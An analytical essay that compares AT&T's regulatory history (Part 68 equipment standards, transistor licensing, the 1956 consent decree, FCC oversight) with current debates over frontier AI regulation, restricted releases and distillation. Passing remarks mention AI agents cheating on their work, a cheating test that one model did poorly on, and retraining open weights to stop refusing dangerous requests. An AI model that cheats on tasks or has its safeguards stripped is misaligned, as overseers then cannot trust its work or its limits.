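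The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) largely supported AT&T's claims about the hazards. It found that uncontrolled connection would be harmful and that the limits in AT&T's tariffs had a sound technical basis. But it also found that engineers could describe the hazards precisely enough for any competent person to understand and guard against them.

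The limit on signal power is a good example. In an amplifier that many calls share, the signals are clearest relative to the noise at an average power of 16 decibels below one milliwatt per channel, written −16 dBm. Usually only one person on a call is talking and some channels are idle, so each customer can safely send about twice that power, which adds 3 decibels. Signals also lose about 1 decibel between the local exchange and the point where engineers measured the load. The limit at the exchange was therefore

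**−16 dBm + 3 dB + 1 dB = −12 dBm, or about 0.06 milliwatts**

AT&T's other limits came from similar calculations:

| Frequency, cycles per second | Limit | What it protected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3,995 | −12 dBm, averaged over three seconds | Other long-distance calls |
| 2,450 to 2,750 | No more power than between 800 and 2,450 | The 2,600-cycle control tone |
| 4,000 to 10,000 | −16 dBm | Radio and television sound carried in the same cables |
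| 10,000 to 25,000 | −24 dBm | A new system for local lines, not yet in wide use |
| 25,000 to 40,000 | −36 dBm | The same new system |
| Above 40,000 | −50 dBm | Picturephone, Bell's video telephone, and some cable systems |

The limits in the last three rows protected the telephone companies' plans as well as their existing customers. A network has to leave room for new services, so this doesn't make the limits wrong, but it means that even a well-founded technical standard can depend on what the dominant company intends to sell.

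The panel concluded that either AT&T's protective devices or a properly enforced programme of published standards would keep the network safe, and that the two could operate together. It found no technical reason why either would seriously restrict innovation, and left the choice to the FCC as an economic and social question. AT&T's devices were therefore adequate, but the network didn't need them if manufacturers could build the same protection into their own products.

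### Part 68

The FCC chose published standards in 1975. The programme became known as Part 68, after its place in the federal rules, and its first version had 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications. *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), in which the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the programme, describes how it worked. A manufacturer registered each model, rather than each telephone, by showing that it met the specifications. Customers could then plug it in without a protective device. They could still use the old devices to connect unregistered equipment.

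The rules gave manufacturers numerical limits to design for. In the 1997 version, the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations* prohibited more than 70 volts on the line for longer than one second, except for certain signalling voltages. Equipment had to meet this limit even after any conceivable failure during use or repair. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) also lists sections on signal power, line balance, labels, changes to registered equipment and withdrawal of registration.

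The FCC required the telephone companies to register their own equipment too, though it exempted nearly everything they already had in use. It reasoned that if only one side had to register, the other could use the procedure to hurt its competitors. The majority of the court thought the companies were trying to keep a "private lawmaking authority" over other manufacturers.

Bell first estimated that complying would cost $350 million, a figure the FCC dismissed as unsupported. After the FCC simplified the programme, Bell estimated the cost at $94 million for the first year. Competitors faced costs too, and one manufacturer said that redesigning its products might cost $500,000.

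Judge Widener dissented. The telephone companies' equipment had been on the lines for about a hundred years, so Widener saw no safety reason to make them register it. Widener's larger objection was that households might pay more. State commissions had let telephone companies charge businesses more than cost for switchboards and extra telephones, and used the surplus to keep home service cheap. A study for the state commissions' association estimated that wider competition in equipment would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. Widener didn't vouch for this figure but thought the FCC should have examined it. The dissent shows that the state regulators who warned about harm to the network had a financial interest in the ban, as AT&T did, because they needed the revenue from Bell's equipment.

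### Whether the harm appeared

In April 1973 the state commissions announced the results of a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment, and concluded that such equipment had already made telephone service worse. They had to get the data from AT&T, which wanted to reverse the Carterfone decision. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Any equipment breaks down sometimes, so the 1,523 cases meant little without that comparison.

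Some customers had long used competitors' equipment without any protective device, which also provided a natural experiment. The FCC eventually found the device unnecessary, and *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, a 1983 appeal ruling, reports that there had been "no demonstration of ... harm" from this equipment.

These findings come mostly from the years before direct connection became common. Later evidence is indirect. Kuhn's table of large telephone failures from 1992 to 1994 has no category for customers' equipment, although by then people had been plugging in their own telephones for over a decade. But a table of large failures would not include a faulty modem that disturbed only a few neighbours.

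At least one device did turn out to be dangerous. Phonemate wanted to connect an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and the FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm. History of Computer Communications reports that the machine had a design fault and could have caused harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit, and Phonemate agreed to build it into every machine. The episode partly supports both sides, because AT&T was right to want protection and the manufacturer could build it into the product.

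Litton, a telephone equipment maker, sued AT&T in 1976, arguing that AT&T had opposed the new standards in bad faith and driven Litton out of the market while it waited for them. Litton won a judgment of $276.8 million after a five-month jury trial, according to the trial judge (Conner, 1985).

AT&T's engineers were right about most of the hazards, and a network with no rules would have been worse. But AT&T decided which equipment was safe while selling its own. It had no reason to look for the cheapest adequate protection, and it could treat the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fit over the mouthpiece, as the same threat as a badly insulated machine. Having a public regulator wasn't enough, because the FCC left this arrangement in place for a long time and adopted AT&T's position in the Hush-A-Phone case. The situation improved once the courts and the FCC required evidence of harm to other people,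 and outside engineers had confirmed that numerical limits would work.

### The same dispute about AI

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for binding safety rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wants mandatory tests of frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly.

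Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, replied in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that such rules would crush Anthropic's competitors. Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. Restrictions on open-weight models would also hurt smaller firms that can't pay to train their own. Customers would then send their requests to a company like Anthropic, because nothing else would count as secure.

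This last prediction closely resembles what happened with the protective devices of 1969. A developer that offers a model through its own service can monitor requests and block dangerous ones, much as AT&T's device limited what reached the line. If the law accepted only that kind of protection, companies that publish weights would have to adopt a competitor's business model to stay in the market.

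David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes a similar charge. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks expects an AI version of the DMV, the state office that licenses drivers, to leave models waiting for approval while Chinese developers carry on.

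Amodei answers that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. The clearest example is California's SB 53, the transparency law that also created the state's incident reports. Anthropic says the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from having to publish safety protocols, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. Amodei also wants to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

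The exemption works well for the example of the ten-person start-up but less well for a mid-sized company, because a fixed cost nearly always weighs less on the largest firm. If the tests for a new model cost $20 million, they would take 4% of annual revenue at a company right at the $500 million threshold, but only 0.03% at Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. Miller gives no estimate of the real cost, and SB 53's publication duty is presumably much cheaper than the tests Amodei now wants.

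Exempting small companies also makes the rules less effective. If the FCC had let small manufacturers ignore the 70-volt limit, their equipment could still have injured telephone workers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to danger as long as only rich companies can train dangerous models, but training costs are falling and open-weight models can already build cheap attacks on browsers. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, and would also cover more of Anthropic's competitors.

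Anthropic is in a much weaker position than AT&T was. It can't disconnect a competitor's customers. AT&T could simply file a tariff, but Anthropic has to persuade legislators, who are considering several federal bills. The tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, whereas AT&T's ban never delayed an AT&T product. Kahn also points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though large chains find such rules easier to follow.

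Critics are right that Anthropic has a commercial interest, but little follows from that about whether the dangers are real. AT&T's interest was much more obvious, and the Academy still found that AT&T's engineers had described real hazards. The telephone case is better evidence about who should write the standard. A frontier developer will know more about its models than any regulator, as AT&T knew more about its network, so a regulator will probably have to ask it for data. The state commissions got their 1,523 cases by asking AT&T, and the conclusion they drew from them didn't hold up.

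### What a Part 68 for AI would need

An AI counterpart would need published limits, tests that outsiders could repeat, and a body with no commercial interest in the result to decide whether a model had passed. The limits would have to apply equally to the companies that helped write them. The UK's AISI and the US government's CAISI already test models, so part of this system exists. Writing the limits would be much harder than it was for telephones.

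Part 68 tests could measure everything a telephone or modem did to the network at one place, the plug, as voltage, power, frequency or imbalance. There is no single place to measure everything an AI model might do. The same model may be harmless when it edits a letter and dangerous when somebody gives it hacking tools and a target, so a test result depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts the tester allows.

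The 70-volt limit is also based on what electric current does to the human body, which doesn't change, but the danger of a given hacking ability depends on how well other people have defended their software. A regulator could ban the release of any model that can break into a current browser for less than $1,000, but it would have to revise the limit whenever browsers improved. The ban would also block models that browser makers want to use to find and fix the same flaws. Nobody has a calculation like the Academy's for amplifiers that would convert a test score into the likely amount of harm.

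Engineers could list most of the ways a telephone might fail. An AI tester also has to consider users who are trying to cause harm, some of whom will have ideas that the tester didn't. Open-weight models can be changed after the test. Part 68 had rules for altering registered equipment and for withdrawing registration, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and any of those people may retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A test of an open-weight model would therefore have to cover what a skilled user could turn it into.

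The burden of proof may be the hardest part of these rulings to apply to AI. The FCC could require evidence of actual or probable harm because a bad telephone usually affected a few lines and left a record of complaints. With AI, the first clear evidence of a serious danger might be a disaster, which is a strong reason to act on weaker evidence. But nearly any capable model might be dangerous, so if that possibility were enough to exclude one, whoever wrote the tests could shut out almost any competitor, as AT&T could before 1968.

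Slow approval could also do much of the damage that critics fear, even if the standard was fair. Followers in AI are often only a few months behind the leaders, so a six-month wait could leave a new competitor's model out of date before anybody was allowed to use it. If the leaders' existing models stayed on sale in the meantime, as the telephone companies' existing equipment did under Part 68, the regulator would repeat the unfairness that Bazelon described in 1956.

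## Transistor licences and the 1956 patent order

AT&T's engineers were teaching other companies to make transistors while its lawyers were telling the FCC that a cup attached to a telephone mouthpiece harmed the public. The teaching began in September 1951, when about 300 people from the Bell System, the armed forces and military contractors spent five days at Bell Laboratories. The engineering magazine EEJournal reports that only US citizens with military clearance could attend. According to PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999), the visitors learned what a transistor could do but went home with "little idea of how to build one". One visitor recalled in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that they saw very little of the laboratories where Bell made the devices, because they "weren't yet patent partners".

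A company became a partner by paying $25,000, or about $245,000 in 2021 money, as an advance on royalties. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) gives the royalty as 5% of a transistor's net selling price until 1953, when Bell cut it to 2%. At 5%, the advance covered the first $500,000 of sales. Bell charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

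In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium that included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. PBS counts 26 companies. EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* cites a Bell history that lists 26 American and 14 foreign licensees, which probably explains the difference. The companies ranged from General Electric and IBM to Texas Instruments, then a small firm.

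These visitors learned how to manufacture transistors, including much that no patent described. Bell printed the material in a book that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". One company, Centralab, sent Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit. Sony licensed the patents a year or two later and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

### Why AT&T shared the transistor

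The US government sued AT&T and Western Electric under antitrust law on 14 January 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents for reasonable fees. The government also accused the Bell System of keeping competitors out by refusing to license patents, so AT&T had an obvious reason to license the transistor to anyone who asked. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, by then president of Bell Laboratories, wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly.

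The engineers gave a different reason for the licences. Jack Morton, who led Bell's transistor development, said the company could not make all the technical contributions itself and "it was in our interest to spread it around". The Bell System would use huge numbers of transistors, so it would gain if somebody else made them cheaper or more reliable. But these accounts date from after the policy was known to have turned out well. Morton's interview was published in 1968, and the internal memos that give the same reason were written about a decade after the licences.

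AT&T also licensed other patents before the suit ended, usually for 1% to 6% of net sales, and charged less to companies that offered their own patents in return. The transistor licences were unusual because Bell gave every buyer the same terms and taught them the technology. The lawsuit therefore probably explains the equal terms better than it explains the decision to license at all. Watzinger and colleagues think AT&T would have been less generous without the suit, which is plausible but impossible to test.

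Sharing the transistor also cost AT&T very little. A licensee could put transistors in radios and hearing aids, but it had almost no chance of selling telephone equipment to the Bell operating companies, which bought from Western Electric. Unlike the answering machine, the transistor didn't seem to threaten AT&T's revenue from calls.

### How much the licences mattered

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often later patents by other companies cited Bell's transistor patents. An inventor whose work builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, so citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed. They compared Bell's patents with patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technical class and number of citations before 1952.

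The two groups received similar numbers of citations until the symposium, and then the transistor patents pulled ahead. Nagler and colleagues also looked at who was citing them:

| Companies citing the transistor patents | Increase, relative to the average for comparison patents | Share of the extra citations |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a symposium | 612% | 33% |
| Did not attend | 99% | 67% |
| All | 136% | 100% |

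Companies that attended responded far more strongly, which suggests that the teaching helped. But they were also the companies most interested in transistors to begin with, so some of the difference would have appeared without it. Two-thirds of the extra citations came from companies that never attended and had to rely on the patents, Bell's books and whatever else they could learn.

When the royalty fell from 2% to nothing in 1956, citations did not rise further. Permission and information seem to have mattered much more than the price, at least when the price was already low.

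These figures are less exact than they look, because Nagler and colleagues could match only 72 transistor patents and hardly any other invention of the period is truly comparable. Watzinger and colleagues had earlier estimated a 52% increase using a broader list of patents. As a check, Nagler and colleagues dropped the comparison group and looked only at citations to the transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications rose sharply after the symposium, while those from within it did not. The direction of the effect therefore seems secure, but it's less clear whether the licences led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or only brought inventions forward by a few years.

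### The settlement of 1956

The government's suit never reached a trial. Judge Thomas Meaney signed a consent decree, a court order on terms both sides had accepted, on 24 January 1956. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, a later ruling on what the settlement allowed, Biunno (1981) notes that the court had taken no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law.

The decree imposed compulsory licensing, which required Bell to let others use its patents. Any applicant could use Bell's 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, without paying a royalty. The exceptions were General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell under a 1932 agreement. For later patents, Bell could charge a reasonable royalty but could not refuse a licence.

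AT&T also had to stay out of every business except regulated telecommunications. It therefore had to sell Westrex, a Western Electric subsidiary that made sound equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955, the trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting* reported that week. It also couldn't sell computers, a restriction its managers did not consider very significant at the time, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. But AT&T kept Western Electric, which the government had sued to separate from it.

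The Department of Defense strongly influenced the outcome of the antitrust case against AT&T. Bell Laboratories had worked on radar and codes during the Second World War, and Bell still ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, AT&T got the case put on hold in 1952 because of the Korean War. After the Eisenhower administration took office, the Attorney General asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in June 1954 in which the only major item was patent licensing. The Secretary of Defense wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would be against the nation's vital interests, and the FCC told the Justice Department that it also saw no need for the separation.

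Investors seem to have thought AT&T got a good deal. By early 1954, as settlement talks began, its shares had risen about 11% relative to those of other large companies, and the gain held when the decree came out. A congressional subcommittee investigated and in 1959 called the decree "devoid of merit". Stanley Barnes, an Assistant Attorney General, had predicted in 1954 that licensing would be "only good window dressing" in the telephone business, because competitors could no longer catch up with Western Electric.

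### What other companies did with the patents

Barnes was right about telephone equipment, but companies in other industries used the patents. Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other companies, matched by year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. They counted only citations by other companies, so Bell could not raise the total by citing itself.

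From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received almost the same number of citations. Bell's patents moved ahead in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them but before the decree was final. The gap closed in 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Before 1955 a comparison patent received 0.183 citations a year. Bell's patents began 0.004 lower, and citations to the comparison patents later fell by 0.064 as they aged. Without the decree, a Bell patent should therefore have received

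**0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year**

It actually received 0.020 more than that, an increase of 17%. If all 7,820 patents had the same increase, the decree led to about 940 additional citations over six years. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the patents making those citations were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of those inventions without the free licence.

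About 70% of the increase came from individual inventors and from young, small firms, meaning those that had filed their first patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Individuals and small firms were probably at a disadvantage before the decree, because Bell liked to exchange licences and they had few patents to offer.

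General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which had their own arrangements with Bell, did not cite its patents more often, as would be expected if the patents had simply become more relevant in 1955. Former Bell employees and their collaborators do not explain the increase either, since their citations fell slightly.

Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, where the government had wanted to help competitors. A company could now copy Bell's designs for switches and telephones, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric, and the ban on foreign attachments was still in force. A witness told Congress that a licence is rather useless if there is "no market in which you can sell the product". In fields such as measuring instruments and audio equipment, AT&T owned patents but did not control the buyers, and new firms could enter.

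Watzinger and colleagues also found that, in the first five years, the total number of patents grew about 25% more in technical fields where Bell had to license a patent than in similar fields where it didn't. This is weaker evidence than the citations, because the growth began in 1953, two years before Bell's patents started to attract more citations.

### Whether the order discouraged research

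The decree gave other companies free use of research that Bell had already finished. Companies that expect to lose their patents might do less research, and a comparison of old patents cannot detect that reduction.

Suppose an unregulated company can spend $100 million on a project. The results will bring in $130 million if it keeps exclusive rights, but only $60 million if a court orders free licences. If p is the chance of such an order, the expected income in millions is

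**130 − 70p**

The company breaks even when p is about 43%. It expects $116 million and goes ahead if p is 20%, but expects $95 million and cancels if p is 50%. A later study of its patents would cover only the projects it chose to fund.

Bell kept up its research after 1956, even though it had to license every new patent at a reasonable royalty and so knew that it could not keep future inventions to itself. Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of its operating revenue until at least 1960. Bell's patent filings did not quite keep pace with those of other companies in the same fields. Bell also built somewhat less on its own earlier patents, but this loss was much smaller than the gain elsewhere. The main change was that Bell moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

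But Bell's subscribers paid for much of this research whether or not the patents earned anything, while the company in the example has to recover its $100 million from customers who can leave. Watzinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much patents encourage their owners to invest, and write that it would be surprising if Bell's mild reaction to the order were typical.

Other companies might have been more worried. IBM accepted a licensing order in the same year and RCA did so in 1958, so a large company with many patents had some reason to expect one. If that fear reduced research across the economy, fewer new patents would have cited either Bell's inventions or the comparison group's. The gap between the two groups could have stayed at 17% while total research fell.

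Even Bell seems to have reacted to the order before it was issued. Patents published before the decree would be free to everyone, while later ones could earn royalties. From early 1955, patents that Bell had filed in 1953 became less likely to be published than similar patents from other companies, which suggests that Bell was delaying them. The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that opening an existing stock of inventions helps newcomers, but it isn't enough to determine whether a regulator should do so repeatedly.

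### Secrets instead of patents

A patent has to describe the invention, so anyone could already read Bell's 7,820 patents before the 1956 decree. The decree only removed the need to pay or negotiate for a licence. Frontier AI developers protect their models mostly by secrecy, so a court that wanted the same effect would have to make them hand over model weights, training data and methods that outsiders have never seen.

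The weights would be easy to hand over, since they can be copied to a disk. Training know-how is closer to what Bell taught in 1952, and only the staff know some of it. Bell taught willingly and hoped to learn something in return. But a developer under a court order could comply by sending thousands of pages of poorly explained notes, and the judge would have trouble proving that it had left out anything important.

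An order to share weights might also add less than the 1956 decree did, because open-weight models are already only months behind the leading ones. But no AI developer controls its customers as AT&T controlled the operating companies, so a newcomer with a good model could find buyers if it could also rent enough computers.

Counting patents also means counting every invention as a benefit. The transistor went into hearing aids and into the bombing systems of military aircraft, and a citation from either counts the same. For AI safety, how others use shared knowledge matters more than how much of it they use. A developer that publishes a reliable way to detect an agent cheating on its work can help make competitors' models safer, and it loses little except a selling point. But if it publishes a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, it may help far more attackers than the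 original model would have reached.

Plenty of AI research falls between these cases. For example, a method for finding flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. The 1956 decree did not try to separate safe patents from dangerous ones, though the government had done so elsewhere. Wartime secrecy orders had delayed 27 of the patents from Bell's transistor group, and in 1951 people with military clearance heard about the transistor first.

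### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used a similar approach for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and offered it only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The participants could use the model to look for flaws but did not learn how to build one like it, whereas Bell's licensees in 1952 were paying to become manufacturers. In principle, this kind of release can help protect software without spreading the capability.

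Defenders had a head start of only two months. On 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months is enough time to fix many flaws in one browser, but not long for a hospital that rarely updates its computers.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was less clear that the model was much better at finding them in practice. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, so restricting the model may have done more to delay attackers than to help the chosen defenders, though delaying attackers would still be a good reason to restrict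 it.

Anthropic also decided who could take part. Any company with $25,000 could apply for a transistor licence, and Bell's standard terms left little room for favouritism. A restricted release can't be open to anyone who pays, because an attacker could pay too. Somebody has to choose the participants, and a developer may prefer its large customers to a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. The same problem arose when AT&T decided which equipment was safe for its network. Anthropic has a better excuse for acting alone, since nobody else could have tested the model before it existed, but an outside body could at least check the list of participants afterwards.

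### Learning from a competitor's answers

Competitors can also learn from a model without permission. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

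Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a reason to favour their own answer, and the public lag figures can't show which is right, because a follower that copied answers and one that did its own research could reach the same score on the same day.

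For the leading developers, distillation works somewhat like a compulsory licence, though no court has ordered it. A follower that trains its model on a leader's answers pays the normal price for them but contributes nothing towards the research behind them. Bell could tolerate free licences because its subscribers kept paying for its research. Anthropic and OpenAI have to recover their costs while they are still ahead, so the incentive problem that the study of the 1956 order could not measure is probably more serious for them.

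A follower can also choose to train on a stronger model's correct answers about programming and leave out that model's refusals to help with an attack, so the capability may spread faster than the precautions. Moonshot had strong general scores but did poorly on Gray Swan's cheating test. This fits the pattern, though a company that did all its own research and neglected safety could get the same result.

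The obvious defence is to let fewer people use the strongest models. This protects the developer's lead as well as the public, and an outsider can't tell from the restriction alone which of the two the developer meant to protect. Bell's delayed patents show that the commercial motive can be enough. But a developer that restricted its model and published its safety methods would keep most of its lead and still help other developers, including those accused of copying.

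## What regulators could see, and the 1984 break-up

The FCC, AT&T's federal regulator, could order the company to hand over its records, a power that outsiders mostly lack when they try to work out why an AI developer has restricted a model. The FCC used this power on a large scale in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, but achieved less than the effort would suggest.

### The investigation of 1935 to 1939

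Federal regulators had received telephone companies' accounts for years before anyone examined them closely. According to the FCC's *Third Annual Report* (1937), the Interstate Commerce Commission had already required the companies to keep uniform accounts and file monthly and annual figures. But it had little money to do anything with them, and in 1934 a congressional committee called federal telephone regulation "nominal". While Congress was drafting the Communications Act that year, AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, objected that a proposal to make the company take competitive bids for its equipment was "revolutionary". History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation* explains that Congress passed the Act quickly by leaving the hardest questions, including what the Bell companies paid each other, for the new FCC to investigate.

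The inquiry began in 1935 with a budget of $750,000, which Congress had doubled to $1.5 million by the end, Time reported. That was a lot of money for the FCC, which had started work in July 1934 with 233 employees, who also had to deal with radio and the telegraph. In 1938 its headquarters still had fewer than 400 people, and the FCC's *Fourth Annual Report* (1939) described it as "gravely understaffed". The agency's only field office for examining accounts, in New York, spent most of its time on telegraph companies.

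Paul Walker, the commissioner in charge, ran the investigation like a congressional inquiry and did not let AT&T call witnesses or cross-examine anyone. His proposed report came out in 1938. According to Time's *Faults Found*, it concluded that the Bell System paid Western Electric unnecessarily high prices for equipment, and that cutting those prices would be the best way to lower telephone rates. It also found that Bell had held back improvements such as the modern handset for years to avoid losses on the older equipment it already had, and that subscribers were paying for advertising that promoted the company's image. Walker wanted the FCC to regulate Western Electric's prices directly and to require competitive bids for everything the Bell companies bought.

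These findings are closer to a prosecutor's case than to a verdict, because AT&T could not test the evidence. AT&T published a point-by-point reply and lobbied the other commissioners. The final report of June 1939 dropped or softened the most controversial points, Congress passed no law, and public attention turned to the approaching war.

The investigation had some smaller effects. Its staff found that AT&T had earned 10.9% on its long-distance business over 22 years, and the company cut its night and Sunday rates by about $4 million while the investigation was still under way. Time put the word "voluntarily" in quotation marks, apparently doubting that the company had acted by choice. New uniform accounts, which took effect in January 1937, separated equipment in service from property held for future use, so a commission could ask whether subscribers should be paying a return on land not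 yet in use. The FCC also began to require a breakdown of what companies earned from licences and general services. The accounting reform was under way before Walker finished, though, so the investigation was only partly responsible for it.

Nobody dealt with Western Electric's prices. When the government sued AT&T in 1949, it asked for competitive bidding all over again.

### A price that one company charges itself

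Suppose Western Electric could make a switch and earn a normal profit by selling it for $100,000, but charged a Bell operating company $110,000. The operating company would add $110,000 to its rate base. AT&T, which owned both companies, would have spent only $100,000 on the switch but would earn a return on $110,000. With a permitted return of 7% and a life of twenty years, subscribers would pay an extra $1,200 in the first year, of which $700 would be profit and $500 depreciation.

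A state commission that checked the books would find a genuine invoice for $110,000. To challenge it, the commission would need to know what the switch had cost to make or what another manufacturer would have charged. State commissions had trouble getting manufacturing costs, which was one reason Congress asked for the investigation. Comparable prices hardly existed for equipment that only Western Electric made, since it sold nearly everything to the Bell System. The FCC had limited authority over equipment prices, and the Federal Judicial Center reports that the FCC admitted in the early 1970s that it could not regulate Western Electric's pricing effectively.

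### Two per cent of the network

For its first thirty years, the FCC controlled AT&T's long-distance profits mainly through informal talks, under a policy it called "continuing surveillance". It opened its first formal case in 1965 and its only thorough review of AT&T's costs in 1971. *Legislative and Regulatory Actions Needed To Deal With a Changing Domestic Telecommunications* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes that review.

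The FCC's inquiry into AT&T took more than six years. About fifty FCC employees and part-time consultants worked on it, and AT&T supplied more than a million pages of documents. The FCC's trial staff spent about $4 million and AT&T nearly $6 million. Even then, the FCC did not try to audit AT&T and generally accepted the company's figures for equipment spending.

The staff's clearest finding was that AT&T had built more long-distance capacity than it was using. They asked the FCC to remove $305.7 million from the interstate rate base, which was about $15.4 billion, so they were objecting to 2% of it. At the 8.5% return that the FCC then allowed, the annual profit at stake was

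**$305.7 million × 0.085 ≈ $26 million**

Subscribers would also have saved the taxes on that profit. AT&T agreed that the network had spare capacity but said it had expected demand to grow faster. New York Telephone had also blamed a mistaken forecast for building too little in the late 1960s, and both explanations may have been true. But the Averch–Johnson effect would also lead a company to build too much, and the FCC had no way to tell whether a forecast was deliberately inflated or simply wrong.

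The FCC accepted that the capacity was excessive but refused to remove any of it from AT&T's rate base, on the grounds that it shared the blame. New interstate lines legally required its approval, and it had never studied how fully AT&T used its existing ones. One FCC official later estimated that these approvals covered only 3% to 5% of the rate base, because the FCC interpreted "lines" to exclude switches. So AT&T kept its return on the whole network partly because the FCC had approved a small part of it with little scrutiny.

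The FCC promised to do better, and by 1979 it had a branch of eight people to study the national telephone network, while Bell Laboratories had about 16,000 employees. The head of the branch told GAO that it would be a long time before the FCC could judge AT&T's service standards well enough to exercise real control. If the standards were too high, subscribers would pay for idle equipment, and if they were too low, subscribers would get busy signals. The FCC could therefore see how reliable the network was but not whether AT&T had chosen a sensible level of reliability. A safety regulator for AI would probably find it even harder to judge whether a developer had tested enough, because too little testing produces no sign as obvious to users as a busy signal.

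The FCC also had trouble enforcing the one number it did set, the maximum return AT&T could earn. AT&T appeared to have earned 10.22% in 1978, when the maximum was 10%, and the FCC put the excess at $99 million. The FCC opened an inquiry in October 1979 that asked, among other things, how to measure AT&T's return. By August 1981 it had not decided what to do.

### Whose costs were they?

Competition made the problem worse, because the FCC now needed to know the cost of each service as well as the total. In 1959 it let large businesses build their own microwave links. AT&T responded in 1961 with TELPAK, a steep discount on private lines for customers who leased many at once. Competitors suspected that ordinary callers were paying for the discount.

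Most of the network served both kinds of customer, so the answer depended on how the FCC divided the shared costs. In a simplified example, a company takes in $40 million a year from private lines. Providing them adds $20 million to its costs, and the cables and buildings they share with ordinary calls cost another $100 million.

| How to count the cost of private lines | Cost, $ million | Revenue, $ million | Result |
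|---|---|---|---|
| Only the costs they add | 20 | 40 | They contribute 20 to shared costs |
| Added costs plus 15% of shared costs | 35 | 40 | They earn 5 |
| Added costs plus 30% of shared costs | 50 | 40 | They lose 10, which other callers must cover |

AT&T favoured something like the first method. The economic argument for it is respectable, because if the private lines disappeared, other callers would have to pay another $20 million. The FCC's staff wanted to divide all the shared costs, partly because they doubted that they could hold AT&T to account under AT&T's method. In 1976 the FCC chose a compromise that divided new equipment according to forecasts of how much each service would use it. But AT&T made the forecasts, and it had no other reason to make them, since it told the FCC that it didn't plan its network service by service. The FCC meant to check the forecasts against actual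 use but never did. It gave up on the method in December 1980, almost twenty years after TELPAK.

AT&T and its critics disagreed about which services subsidized others. AT&T had long said that profits from long-distance calls kept local service cheap, while its critics feared that profits from the local monopoly would pay for price cuts elsewhere. GAO examined the long-distance subsidy and found it unclear how large it was, or whether it existed at all.

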